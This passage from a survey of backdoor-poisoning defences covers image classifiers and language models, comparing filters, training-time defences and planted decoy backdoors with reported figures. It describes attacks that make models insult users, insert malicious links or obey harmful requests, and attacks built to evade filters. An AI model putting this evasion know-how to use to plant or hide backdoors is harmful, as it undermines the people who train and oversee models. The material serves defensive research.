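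The covariance estimate must be robust, meaning that a minority of arbitrary points cannot distort it much. An ordinary estimate includes the poison's contribution, so whitening with it flattens the signal the defender wants. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that in such a case the top direction is effectively random. For the attack with 125 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

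The last step scores each whitened representation $\tilde h_i$ by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened examples. With $\alpha = 0$, every direction has equal weight. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends more and more on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ because each extreme fails on some attacks. Against one attack with 500 poisoned images, the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data and $\alpha = 4$ left none. Against a much weaker attack with 62, equal weights left 22 and $\alpha = 4$ left five.

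In these experiments, SPECTRE reduced the success rate of every pixel attack to 0.2% or less. It also removed all the poison in the clean-label attacks reported in the main comparison. In one of those attacks, which used 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures found one and activation clustering found 17.

The defender still has to supply the poison share, since SPECTRE also removes 1.5 times the assumed number. But SPECTRE can identify the target class by running on each class and choosing the one with the highest average score. This gave the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. In the running example, the defender would then discard 750 images instead of 7,500.

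The proof for the robust estimator assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution and that there are many more examples than a CIFAR-10 class provides. In these experiments, the representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only about 5,000 images. The evidence that SPECTRE works on real images is therefore experimental, and the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Grouping examples by what they teach

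Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, avoid representations altogether. They rely instead on the assumption that neither kind of example, poisoned or clean, helps a network classify the other. For two sets of examples $S$ and $T$, they define

$$e(S \mid T) = \text{expected error on } S \text{ after training on a random part of } S \cup T.$$

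$T$ is compatible with $S$ if adding $T$ does not raise this error ($e(S \mid T) \le e(S)$). Photos of airplanes by two photographers would normally be compatible, but clean photos of frogs are not compatible with photos of frogs labelled "airplane".

Jin and colleagues prove that if the poisoned and clean data are fully incompatible, the smallest subset with the lowest possible error on itself is either all clean or all poisoned. Finding that subset exactly would mean checking every subset, so they approximate it. The algorithm trains on a random sample, computes the loss on the entire dataset and keeps the examples with the lowest loss. It repeats this, keeping fewer examples each time, until a network can learn the remaining group by training on only part of it. It then sets this group aside and starts again on the rest.

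The defender must then decide which groups are clean. The algorithm trains one network on each group, and each network votes for every group in which it classifies more than half of the examples correctly. A vote has the weight of the group that the network was trained on, and a group stays in the training set if it gets more than half of the total weight. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the poison rate, but clean examples must be in the majority.

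Jin and colleagues tested the method on 165 combinations of attack, trigger and classes, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs. They counted a defence as successful if adding the trigger changed fewer than 1% of test images from the correct class to the one the attacker wanted. The method succeeded in 134 cases. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 91%. On 24 dirty-label attacks, the method succeeded 22 times, while the best of three older filters succeeded five times.

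### Searching for the strongest feature

The detector of Khaddaj and colleagues assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by the effect of one more example. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin (the network's score for an example's given label minus its highest score for any other label) on examples with the feature, when the training data contain $k$ other examples with it. The strength at $k$ is

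$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

The margin for an image of a frog with a white square and the label "airplane" rises quickly as more images with the square enter the training data, while adding one more picture with grass in it changes the margin very little.

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the influence of every training example on every other. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks per experiment, typically each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each example, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin from which examples were in the training set. The fitted weights form a matrix with one row and one column per example. Poisoned examples strongly raise one another's margins, so their weights form a block of large values in this matrix.

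If the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a sufficient margin and the linear formulas are accurate, the best-scoring block of the right size consists of exactly the poisoned examples. Finding that block is computationally intractable in general, and the defender doesn't know how many examples are poisoned, so doesn't know the right size. In practice, the defender tries several sizes, runs a local search from 1,000 random starting points for each size, scores examples by how often they appear in the results, and removes the highest-scoring 10%.

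This makes the detector less dependent on a known poison rate, but does not remove the dependence. In one experiment with heavy poisoning, half of the training data already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% subsets and removing 20% of the examples instead of 10%. A real defender would not have known to make either change, because the researchers relied on knowing the poison rate.

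### How the filters compare and where they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues ran all five filters on the same eight attacks. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the retrained network assigned to their true class, so higher is better. Without a trigger, the undefended networks classified 86% to 87% of images correctly. Rows with the same description are separate experiments, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

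| Attack and poison ratio | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Compatibility | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 20 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 86 | 85 |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 13 | 14 | 13 | – | 86 | 83 |
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 50 | 78 | 49 | 45 | 86 | 84 |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 11 | 13 | 11 | – | 85 | 84 |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 76 | 85 | 83 | 81 | 86 | 84 |
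| Clean-label, 5% | 42 | 86 | 51 | 51 | 86 | 85 |
| Clean-label, unmodified images, 5% | 72 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 82 | 84 |
| Clean-label, unmodified images, 10% | 52 | 72 | 57 | 52 | 71 | 85 |

The three filters that use representations did much worse here than in the papers that introduced them. SPECTRE made almost no difference to the first attack, even though Khaddaj and colleagues ran its published code. They used a different network and different attack settings, so it is unclear which change mattered. Still, the results show that a filter's success in one experimental setup is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

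Several of these methods work less well at high poison rates. Spectral signatures hardly helped against the dirty-label attacks at 5%. The compatibility method remained effective in this table, but in the tests by Jin and colleagues it succeeded in 50 of 55 cases when 5% of the source class was poisoned and only 36 of 55 at 20%. At 20%, it succeeded against only one of eight CIFAR-10 attacks that used a larger trigger image, such as a copyright sign.

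The compatibility assumption fails in the last row of the table, where the poisoned images are ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with a trigger added. The strongest-feature detector handled this attack well, but it discards more clean data than the compatibility method. It reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points across the eight experiments, while the compatibility method reduced it by less than one point.

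The most serious problem for filters based on representations is an attacker who expects them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker who controls only the data can get around activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do in 2018. They confirmed that poisoned and clean examples separate under many existing attacks, then designed poisoned data that keep the two groups close together in representation space. These attacks still succeeded at a high rate, barely affected clean accuracy and got past existing filters of this type.

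Hayase and colleagues tested spectral signatures against a simpler evasive attack, which hides its signal from the single direction that the filter examines. With 500 poisoned images, the filter had cut the ordinary pixel attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%, but the evasive version still succeeded 91.4% of the time after filtering. SPECTRE stopped the evasive version completely, but Qi and colleagues' later attacks target the separation that SPECTRE also depends on. The other two filters don't use representations, so an attack of this kind doesn't automatically defeat them.

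### Filtering fine-tuning data for language models

The filters above were mostly designed for classifiers. Data for fine-tuning a language model often consist of questions with free-text answers, so there may be no classes to filter one by one. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each example by the change it would make to the model. It runs before fine-tuning and needs neither trusted clean data nor a known poison rate.

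For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's final layer, which turns internal activations into scores for the next token. This gradient is a large matrix that describes how training on the example would alter that layer. The method takes a part of it and computes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$, which measure the size of the change in different directions. It divides them by their sum to obtain shares $p_j$ and calculates the normalised entropy

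$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 matter equally. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their training the model on both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. To set the cut-off, GradSentry draws a smooth curve of how often each score occurs and looks for the valley between a peak at low scores and a peak at high scores.

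The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The triggers were inserted words, a fixed sentence, words spread over several parts of the prompt, and a Bible-like writing style. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. High scores also marked poisoned examples on six other models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Mistral and GLM. On Llama-2-7B, the method found all the poisoned examples when they made up between 1% and 90% of the data, while filters based on clustering often failed in that range.

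When GradSentry makes mistakes, it removes clean examples. On WebQA, the smallest dataset, 340 of the 3,401 examples were poisoned, and the reported scores for one attack imply that GradSentry also removed about 270 clean ones. An older filter that clusters gradients removed almost no clean examples there and missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones, too few to leave a working backdoor. When the data contained no poison, GradSentry kept 97% of examples on average and 89% on WebQA, while the clustering filter kept 79% on average and 52% on WebQA.

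A clean dataset has no second peak, so GradSentry falls back on a fixed cut-off of 0.7, which Zhao and colleagues chose from their own experiments. In hindsight, the best cut-off was about 0.70 for Qwen and Mistral but about 0.80 for two other models. A defender with a different model might therefore lose more clean data than these figures suggest.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and mixes ordinary text into the poisoned examples to lower their scores. GradSentry still found all the poisoned examples. The team did not test poisoned examples optimised directly against the score, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

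Every attack in the study also had the same conspicuous goal of making the model add a malicious link to its answer. The score comes from the layer that produces the output, so it should work best when the output is unusual. An attack whose poisoned answers look ordinary, like the one in *Phantom Transfer* that passes on a sentiment, could be much harder to detect this way.

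## Training so that the backdoor is not learned

A filter can miss enough poison to leave a working backdoor, so several defences change how the network is trained. They keep most or all of the suspect data and try to stop the network from linking the trigger to the target label, or to break that link afterwards. Some need no trusted clean data, while others need a little of it, a pretrained model, or examples that the defender writes.

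### Why poisoned examples reach a low loss early

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss during training. Under every attack, the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes over the training data). For six of the nine attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

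A network has to learn many shapes, poses and backgrounds to recognise frogs, but only one pattern to recognise the white square, which looks the same in every poisoned picture. Stronger attacks and higher poison rates made the loss fall even faster. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs more poisoned examples.

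Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs does not work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and the ones that remain in the training set can be enough to plant the backdoor. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images also have a low loss.

### Isolating 1% of the data and unlearning it

Anti-backdoor learning starts by widening the gap between poisoned and clean images. It replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

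$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{isolate}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a loss floor. While an image's loss is above $\gamma$, training proceeds as usual. Once the loss falls below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. The default is $\gamma = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the labelled class. Clean images hover around the floor, while the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it drops below. After 20 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

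When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with a BadNets trigger, only 26% of the images isolated with no floor were poisoned, compared with 100% of those isolated with a floor of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5.

The defender then makes the network unlearn the isolated images. If $D_b$ is the isolated set and $D_c$ the rest, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{D_b}[\ell].$$

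The minus sign produces gradient ascent on the isolated images, so the network gets worse at assigning their labels to them. These images share the trigger, so this weakens the link between the trigger and the target label. In their experiments, Li and colleagues trained on the full dataset for 60 epochs after isolation to recover clean accuracy, then unlearned for the last 20 of the 100 epochs with a very low learning rate.

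Most of the defense's effect comes from the unlearning step. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and the defender isolated 1% of the training data, retraining from scratch without the isolated images left the attack success rate at 100%, because most of the poisoned images remained. Unlearning the same isolated images reduced the rate to 3%.

In the running example, the isolated 1% is the same size as the poisoned set, so ideally it consists of the 500 images with a white square. Li and colleagues tested six attacks at this poison rate. The method cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 99.5% to 3.0% and that of a blended trigger from 99.5% to 8.6%. It was least effective against a trigger that varies from image to image, which still succeeded 13.4% of the time. The success rates of two clean-label attacks fell from 54% and 62% to almost zero. Clean accuracy rose in all six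 tests, but the undefended networks had trained without random flipping and cropping, which may explain part of the gain.

At a 10% poison rate, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. While still isolating only 1% of the data, the method also worked against a BadNets trigger when 70% of the images were poisoned. Against a blended trigger, the attack still succeeded 27% of the time at a 50% poison rate and 62% of the time at 70%.

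### When the isolated images are clean

Suppose only 400 of the 500 isolated images are poisoned. The other 100 are clean images that the network learned unusually quickly, perhaps airplanes in profile against a blue sky. Unlearning teaches the network not to call these pictures airplanes. Another 100 poisoned images remain in the rest of the data, where ordinary training keeps reinforcing the network's response to the white square. This method can therefore harm accuracy on the easiest images of a class, whereas the spectral signatures filter tends to discard the least typical clean images.

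If the dataset contains no poison, all 500 isolated images are clean, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy then dropped from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 96.4% on German road signs. The losses can be larger under attack. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, which proposes a competing method, reports that anti-backdoor learning reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 84.1% under WaNet's warping attack, and from 93.8% to 82.7% when the trigger was a faint reflection. The paper attributes both drops to clean images in the isolated set.

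The same paper also found that the method needed separate tuning for different attacks, so it reported the best results from a grid search over the settings. With this tuning, the warping attack succeeded only 2.2% of the time. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the method against a warping attack at the same 5% poison rate, and the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that tuned results may overstate how well the method works in practice. A defender would need to know the trigger to measure the attack success rate and choose the settings that minimize it.

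Some triggers are also no easier to learn than ordinary features. In a label-specific attack, the target depends on the true class, so a frog with a white square is classified as a horse, and a truck with a white square as a cat. The network has to recognise the frog before it can apply the rule. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) found in *Training with More Confidence* that such an attack on road signs still succeeded 93.9% of the time after anti-backdoor learning. Even an ordinary single-target attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 100% of the time when they used VGG16, an older network design. They suggest that such networks don't learn the trigger quickly enough for its low loss to stand out.

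### Learning features without labels

The white square is useful to the network only because it comes with the label "airplane". Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, therefore keep the labels out of the early training:

1. Train the network's feature layers on the images alone. The training program makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and rewards the network for giving them similar representations.
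2. Freeze these layers and train only the final layer with the labels.
3. Keep the labels of the images with the lowest loss, discard the other labels, and train the whole network on both groups by semi-supervised learning, which also makes use of unlabelled images.

After the label-free training, an image of a frog with a white square has a representation close to those of other frogs. Its label, "airplane", fits that representation badly, so its loss is high, and the defender discards the label but keeps the image. A clean image that loses its label can still contribute to training, so Huang and colleagues do not try to separate poisoned and clean examples exactly.

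This defence needs no clean data at all. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 0.9% and that of a blended trigger from 98.2% to 0.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.5% with BadNets and from 94.3% to 92.6% with the blended trigger. However, the defence is slow. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports that it took nearly 13 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with less than one hour for anti-backdoor learning.

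Training the final layer on all the labels can also plant the backdoor. The same paper gives this as the reason an input-aware attack, whose trigger changes with each image, still succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Clean-label attacks can succeed because their poisoned images are labeled correctly. For example, an airplane with a white square is close to other airplanes in representation space, so it keeps its label and the network can learn the trigger from it. Xu and colleagues found that three clean-label attacks still succeeded between 58% and 98% of the time.

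### Moving examples between two pools

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* maintains a trusted pool, whose labels the network uses, and a suspect pool, whose labels it ignores. The trusted pool starts with ten clean images per class, and everything else starts in the suspect pool. On CIFAR-10, the defender trains by semi-supervised learning for 120 epochs and keeps updating the pools:

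- For the first 60 epochs, the trusted pool takes in the images with the lowest loss in each class, in slowly growing numbers.
- For the next 30 epochs, it takes in the images with the lowest loss in the whole dataset, which admits fewer poisoned images from the target class.
- For the last 30 epochs, it also takes in clean images that the network finds difficult.

In this method a low loss suggests that an image is clean, whereas in anti-backdoor learning it suggests that the image is poisoned. This is because the network here has not trained on the suspect labels. It has learned what frogs look like from trusted examples, so a frog labelled "airplane" has a high loss.

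Some clean images also have a high loss, such as a frog photographed from an odd angle. To find them, the defender makes a temporary copy of the network and trains it on the entire dataset, with labels, for one epoch. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly because the trigger is easy to learn, while the loss on difficult clean images barely changes. The defender adds the images whose loss fell least to the trusted pool and discards the copy. Without this step, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

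Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.4% to 1.1%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.3%. Five of the attacks poisoned 5% of the data, and the sixth, a clean-label attack, poisoned a quarter of the target class. When an attacker designed the trigger so that poisoned and clean images would have similar drops in loss, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time.

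The 100 starting images are trusted clean data, but there are few enough to check by hand. The defence tolerated up to three poisoned images among them. With four, the blended attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the clean-label attack 98.9%. If 5% of the training images are poisoned and mislabelled as the target class, they make up about a third of the images with that label. A defender who drew ten images with that label at random, without checking them, would get at least four poisoned ones about 44% of the time.

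Another version starts from 100 clean ImageNet pictures, so the defender needs no clean examples from the suspect dataset but must still trust that ImageNet is clean. This version kept the success rates of four attacks at 3.5% or below, with clean accuracy above 92%.

### Resetting neurons that carry the trigger

Wang and colleagues look for the trace that a trigger leaves in the network. Stamping a trigger onto an image $x$ gives

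$$\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $m$ marks the pixels to overwrite, $t$ contains their new values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Every image with the white square has the same 27 colour values in that corner, so all such images lie on one flat slice of the space of possible images. Wang and colleagues prove that if an attack always succeeds and no other trigger works, the images that set off the backdoor form exactly one such slice, called a hyperplane.

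They link these flat regions to the network's neurons. Most image networks pass each neuron's value through the function $\max(0,x)$, which bends only at zero, so a neuron whose value is almost always positive behaves like a linear function. In their experiments, triggered inputs pushed the neurons that carried the backdoor into this positive range.

NONE, which requires no clean data, trains the network and flags every neuron whose activation is positive for at least 95% of the training examples. For each flagged neuron, it estimates the normal range of activations and discards examples whose activations fall far outside it. It then resets the flagged neurons to new initial values and resumes training.

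Across single-target, label-specific and clean-label attacks on four image datasets, NONE cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%, while anti-backdoor learning left it at 68.6%. On CIFAR-10, with a 5% poisoning rate and a modern network, NONE cut the single-target attack's success rate from 100% to 1.1%, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 93.6%. Clean accuracy fell more on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by four to five points.

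NONE fails against large triggers. The attack's success rate with NONE was 5% for a square of 9 by 9 pixels, 32% for 15 by 15 and 99.8% for 20 by 20. Wang and colleagues consider such large triggers impractical because an administrator would notice them. That is reasonable for solid patches, since a 20-by-20 square covers 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem also doesn't cover blended triggers, which keep part of every original pixel value and so don't move all images onto one flat slice.

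### A pretrained model in place of clean data

Huo and Wolter (2025) observe that a backdoored network often still recognises the object behind the trigger. When their network misclassified images with a BadNets trigger as trucks, it usually ranked the true class second. They therefore train a second network on the first one's output probabilities, leaving out the class given by each image's label. From a picture of a dog labelled "truck", the second network then learns mainly that the picture resembles a dog.

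The step of NT-ML that uses only the suspect data is too weak to serve as a defence. It lowered the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 78%. The rate fell to 3.3% only after the two networks had trained each other on clean images equal to 5% of the training set. NT-ML is therefore a repair method for defenders who have clean data.

Xu and colleagues use a trusted model instead. CLIP is a public model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and it can classify a picture by judging which class name fits it best. The defender gives each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ two scores:

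$$S_i^{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad S_i^{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The second score, or model score, comes from a network trained on the suspect data for five epochs. A frog labelled "airplane" has a high CLIP score because the label does not match the image. An airplane with a white square has a normal CLIP score, but the network learns it unusually fast, so its model score is low. The defender treats an image as suspect if it is in the top 10% by CLIP score or the bottom 10% by model score. An image counts as clean if it is outside both the top 20% by CLIP score and the bottom 20% by model score. The defender sets the rest aside.

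In the running example, this rule flags between 5,000 and 10,000 images, of which at most 500 are poisoned. Unlearning so many clean images could do a lot of damage, so during fine-tuning the network relearns the clean set, unlearns the labels of the suspect set with a small weight, and imitates CLIP's predictions on the suspect set. The average attack success rate was 0.1% with all three parts and 53.5% without the imitation.

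The table gives attack success rates from Xu and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate. In the label-only attacks, the attacker changes training labels but not the images.

| Attack | No defence | Anti-backdoor learning | Decoupled training | Adaptive splitting | CLIP-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Blended pattern | 99.8 | 4.4 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
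| Warping (WaNet) | 96.9 | 81.2 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 0.3 |
| Input-aware (IAB) | 94.9 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| Sample-specific (SSBA) | 97.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Clean-label (CTRL) | 95.9 | 2.4 | 57.8 | 89.3 | 0.1 |
| Clean-label, wave pattern (SIG) | 93.9 | 0.4 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Clean-label, Turner and colleagues | 98.4 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
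| Label-only (FLIP) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 1.6 | 62.2 | 0.5 |
| Label-only (GCB) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 97.2 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 | 0.2 |

The three older defences have nearly the same average but different weaknesses. Anti-backdoor learning handled all the clean-label attacks but failed against the label-only ones, which add no pattern that would make the poisoned images easy to learn. Decoupled training did well against the label-only attacks and poorly against the clean-label ones. It also failed completely against the blended trigger here, although Huang and colleagues had reduced that attack's success rate to 0.3%.

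The CLIP-guided defence also raised average clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2% and took less than three minutes after the initial training. Its main limitation is that CLIP must already be able to do the task to some degree. In tests on 17 datasets, the defence failed on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly and the BPP attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

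CLIP may itself contain a backdoor, since the version in these experiments was trained on LAION-2B, and attackers can cheaply poison huge collections of web images like this one. Xu and colleagues planted a BadNets trigger in CLIP and found that the defence still worked, even when the suspect data contained the same trigger and target. This trigger is easy to learn, so the defence could detect it from the suspect network's low loss. An attacker who planted a slowly learned trigger in both CLIP and the training data might evade both scores.

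### Planting a second backdoor

*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, 2023) proposes that defenders add a harmless backdoor of their own to suppress the attacker's backdoor on poisoned inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026) takes a related approach for image classifiers, adding a shortcut branch to the network to separate poisoned knowledge from ordinary knowledge during training.

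For language models, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, plant several backdoors and then remove them. The defender picks four short triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pairs each with a fixed string of random words. Each pair replaces 1% of the fine-tuning data. The model trains on everything, including any examples the attacker has poisoned. The defender then takes 128 clean examples, adds the planted triggers to them and fine-tunes with the loss

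$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Here $x$ is an instruction and $y$ is its proper answer. $x_d$ is the instruction with a planted trigger, and $y_d$ is the random words. $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and CE is the usual training loss. The last term rewards the model for preferring the proper answer when a planted trigger is present.

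This also weakens the attacker's backdoor, because the model partly merges the two kinds of trigger. After the planting stage, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words, and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour. The two kinds of trigger also changed the model's activations in directions that overlapped far more than random directions would.

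Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions, to make models insult users or refuse to answer. The triggers were a rare token, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and the writing style of another model. On Llama2-7B, the attacks succeeded between 84% and 96% of the time without the defence and at most 3.7% of the time with it. After fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without planted triggers, most of the attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Success rates with the defence were similarly low on Qwen3-8B, but the defended models answered only 77% to 89% of ordinary instructions properly, compared with 90% for a cleanly trained model.

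The results depended heavily on the number of planted triggers. On a smaller Qwen model, four triggers kept the success rate of every attack on the insulting behaviour below 1%. With a single trigger, the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, the four attacks had success rates between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suspect that with too many triggers, the model learns to respond specially to anything unusual. A defender cannot test which number is right without knowing the attack. The method also needs 128 trusted clean examples, although checking that many by hand is realistic.

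Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant just one backdoor, with the same aim as the attacker's. They measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big],$$

where $g(x,t)$ is the prompt with the trigger added. They compared triggers that all made the model obey harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means identical directions). For different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was often still 0.6 to 0.8.

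The defender adds 200 harmful requests to the training data, each containing a dummy trigger and paired with a harmful answer. The defender also adds harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model stays safe in general. After training, the defender fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger but are answered with refusals. In tests with 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones, the attacker's triggers worked between 52% and 90% of the time before this last step and at most 3% of the time after it. This held for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their scores on a test of general helpfulness did not fall.

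Both the dummy trigger and the refusals matter. In a variant for models that have already been trained, fine-tuning Llama on plain refusals left the three attacks with success rates of 58%, 88% and 24%, compared with 1%, 7% and 2% with the dummy backdoor.

The defender needs no clean sample of the suspect data but has to supply trusted examples of both the harmful behaviour and the correct response, which requires knowing what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made the model open its answers with an insult did not reliably remove one that made it obey harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors for different aims, though this could take more computation and make the model less useful. They did not test an attacker who knows the defence and designs a backdoor that changes the activations in a different direction.

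## Training against small changes to the input

A dummy backdoor works best when the defender can guess what the attacker wants, whereas adversarial training relies on a guess about the trigger. Researchers developed adversarial training to stop networks from misclassifying pictures that someone has altered at test time, too slightly for people to notice. If a network gives the same answer for every picture within some distance of the original, a trigger that moves the picture by less than that distance can't change the answer. The defender can use this method without having clean data or finding the poisoned examples.

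### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each picture as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ is the permitted set, which contains every altered version of $x_i$ that the defender wants the network to withstand. For each picture, the training program makes a small change in the direction that raises the loss most, moves the result back into the permitted set if it falls outside, and repeats this several times. It then updates the parameters using the altered picture and the original label. With five steps per picture, training takes roughly six times as much computation as usual.

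The permitted set expresses the defender's assumption about what a trigger can do to an input. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested four kinds:

- **L-infinity:** every colour value may change by at most $\epsilon$. They tried limits from 4/255 to 16/255, or 4 to 16 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.
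- **L2:** the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most $\epsilon$. They tried 64/255 to 512/255, or about 0.25 to 2.
- **Spatial:** pixels may move slightly, which bends the picture.
- **Perceptual:** any change is allowed that keeps a network's internal activations close to those for the original.

### When the training data already contain the trigger

The argument for adversarial training does not account for the poison in the defender's training data. The network also learns to keep answering "airplane" when the poisoned pictures change slightly.

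The adversarial loss is low only if the network classifies every image within $\epsilon$ of a clean frog as "frog" and every image within $\epsilon$ of a poisoned frog as "airplane". For a frog $x$ and the same frog with a trigger $t$ added, these two regions overlap only if $\lVert t\rVert \le 2\epsilon$. If the trigger is itself a permitted change, the two requirements conflict, and the 4,900 or more clean frogs outweigh the 56 or so poisoned ones. If the trigger is larger than $2\epsilon$, the network can meet both requirements, which gives it a backdoor that small changes to the input cannot switch off.

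Adversarial training can work against backdoors. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes an attack on handwritten digits with an "X" as the trigger. The attack succeeded essentially every time after ordinary training, even with the smallest amount of poison, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. As the amount of poison grew, the adversarially trained network's error rate on its training examples also rose from 2% to 33%, presumably because it could not fit the false labels.

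That training error could itself be a sign of poisoning. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training can detect that a dataset contains a backdoor, but it leaves open how far this holds for deep networks. On harder datasets, adversarially trained networks misclassify many clean pictures anyway, so a defender with no clean data would struggle to tell how much error is normal.

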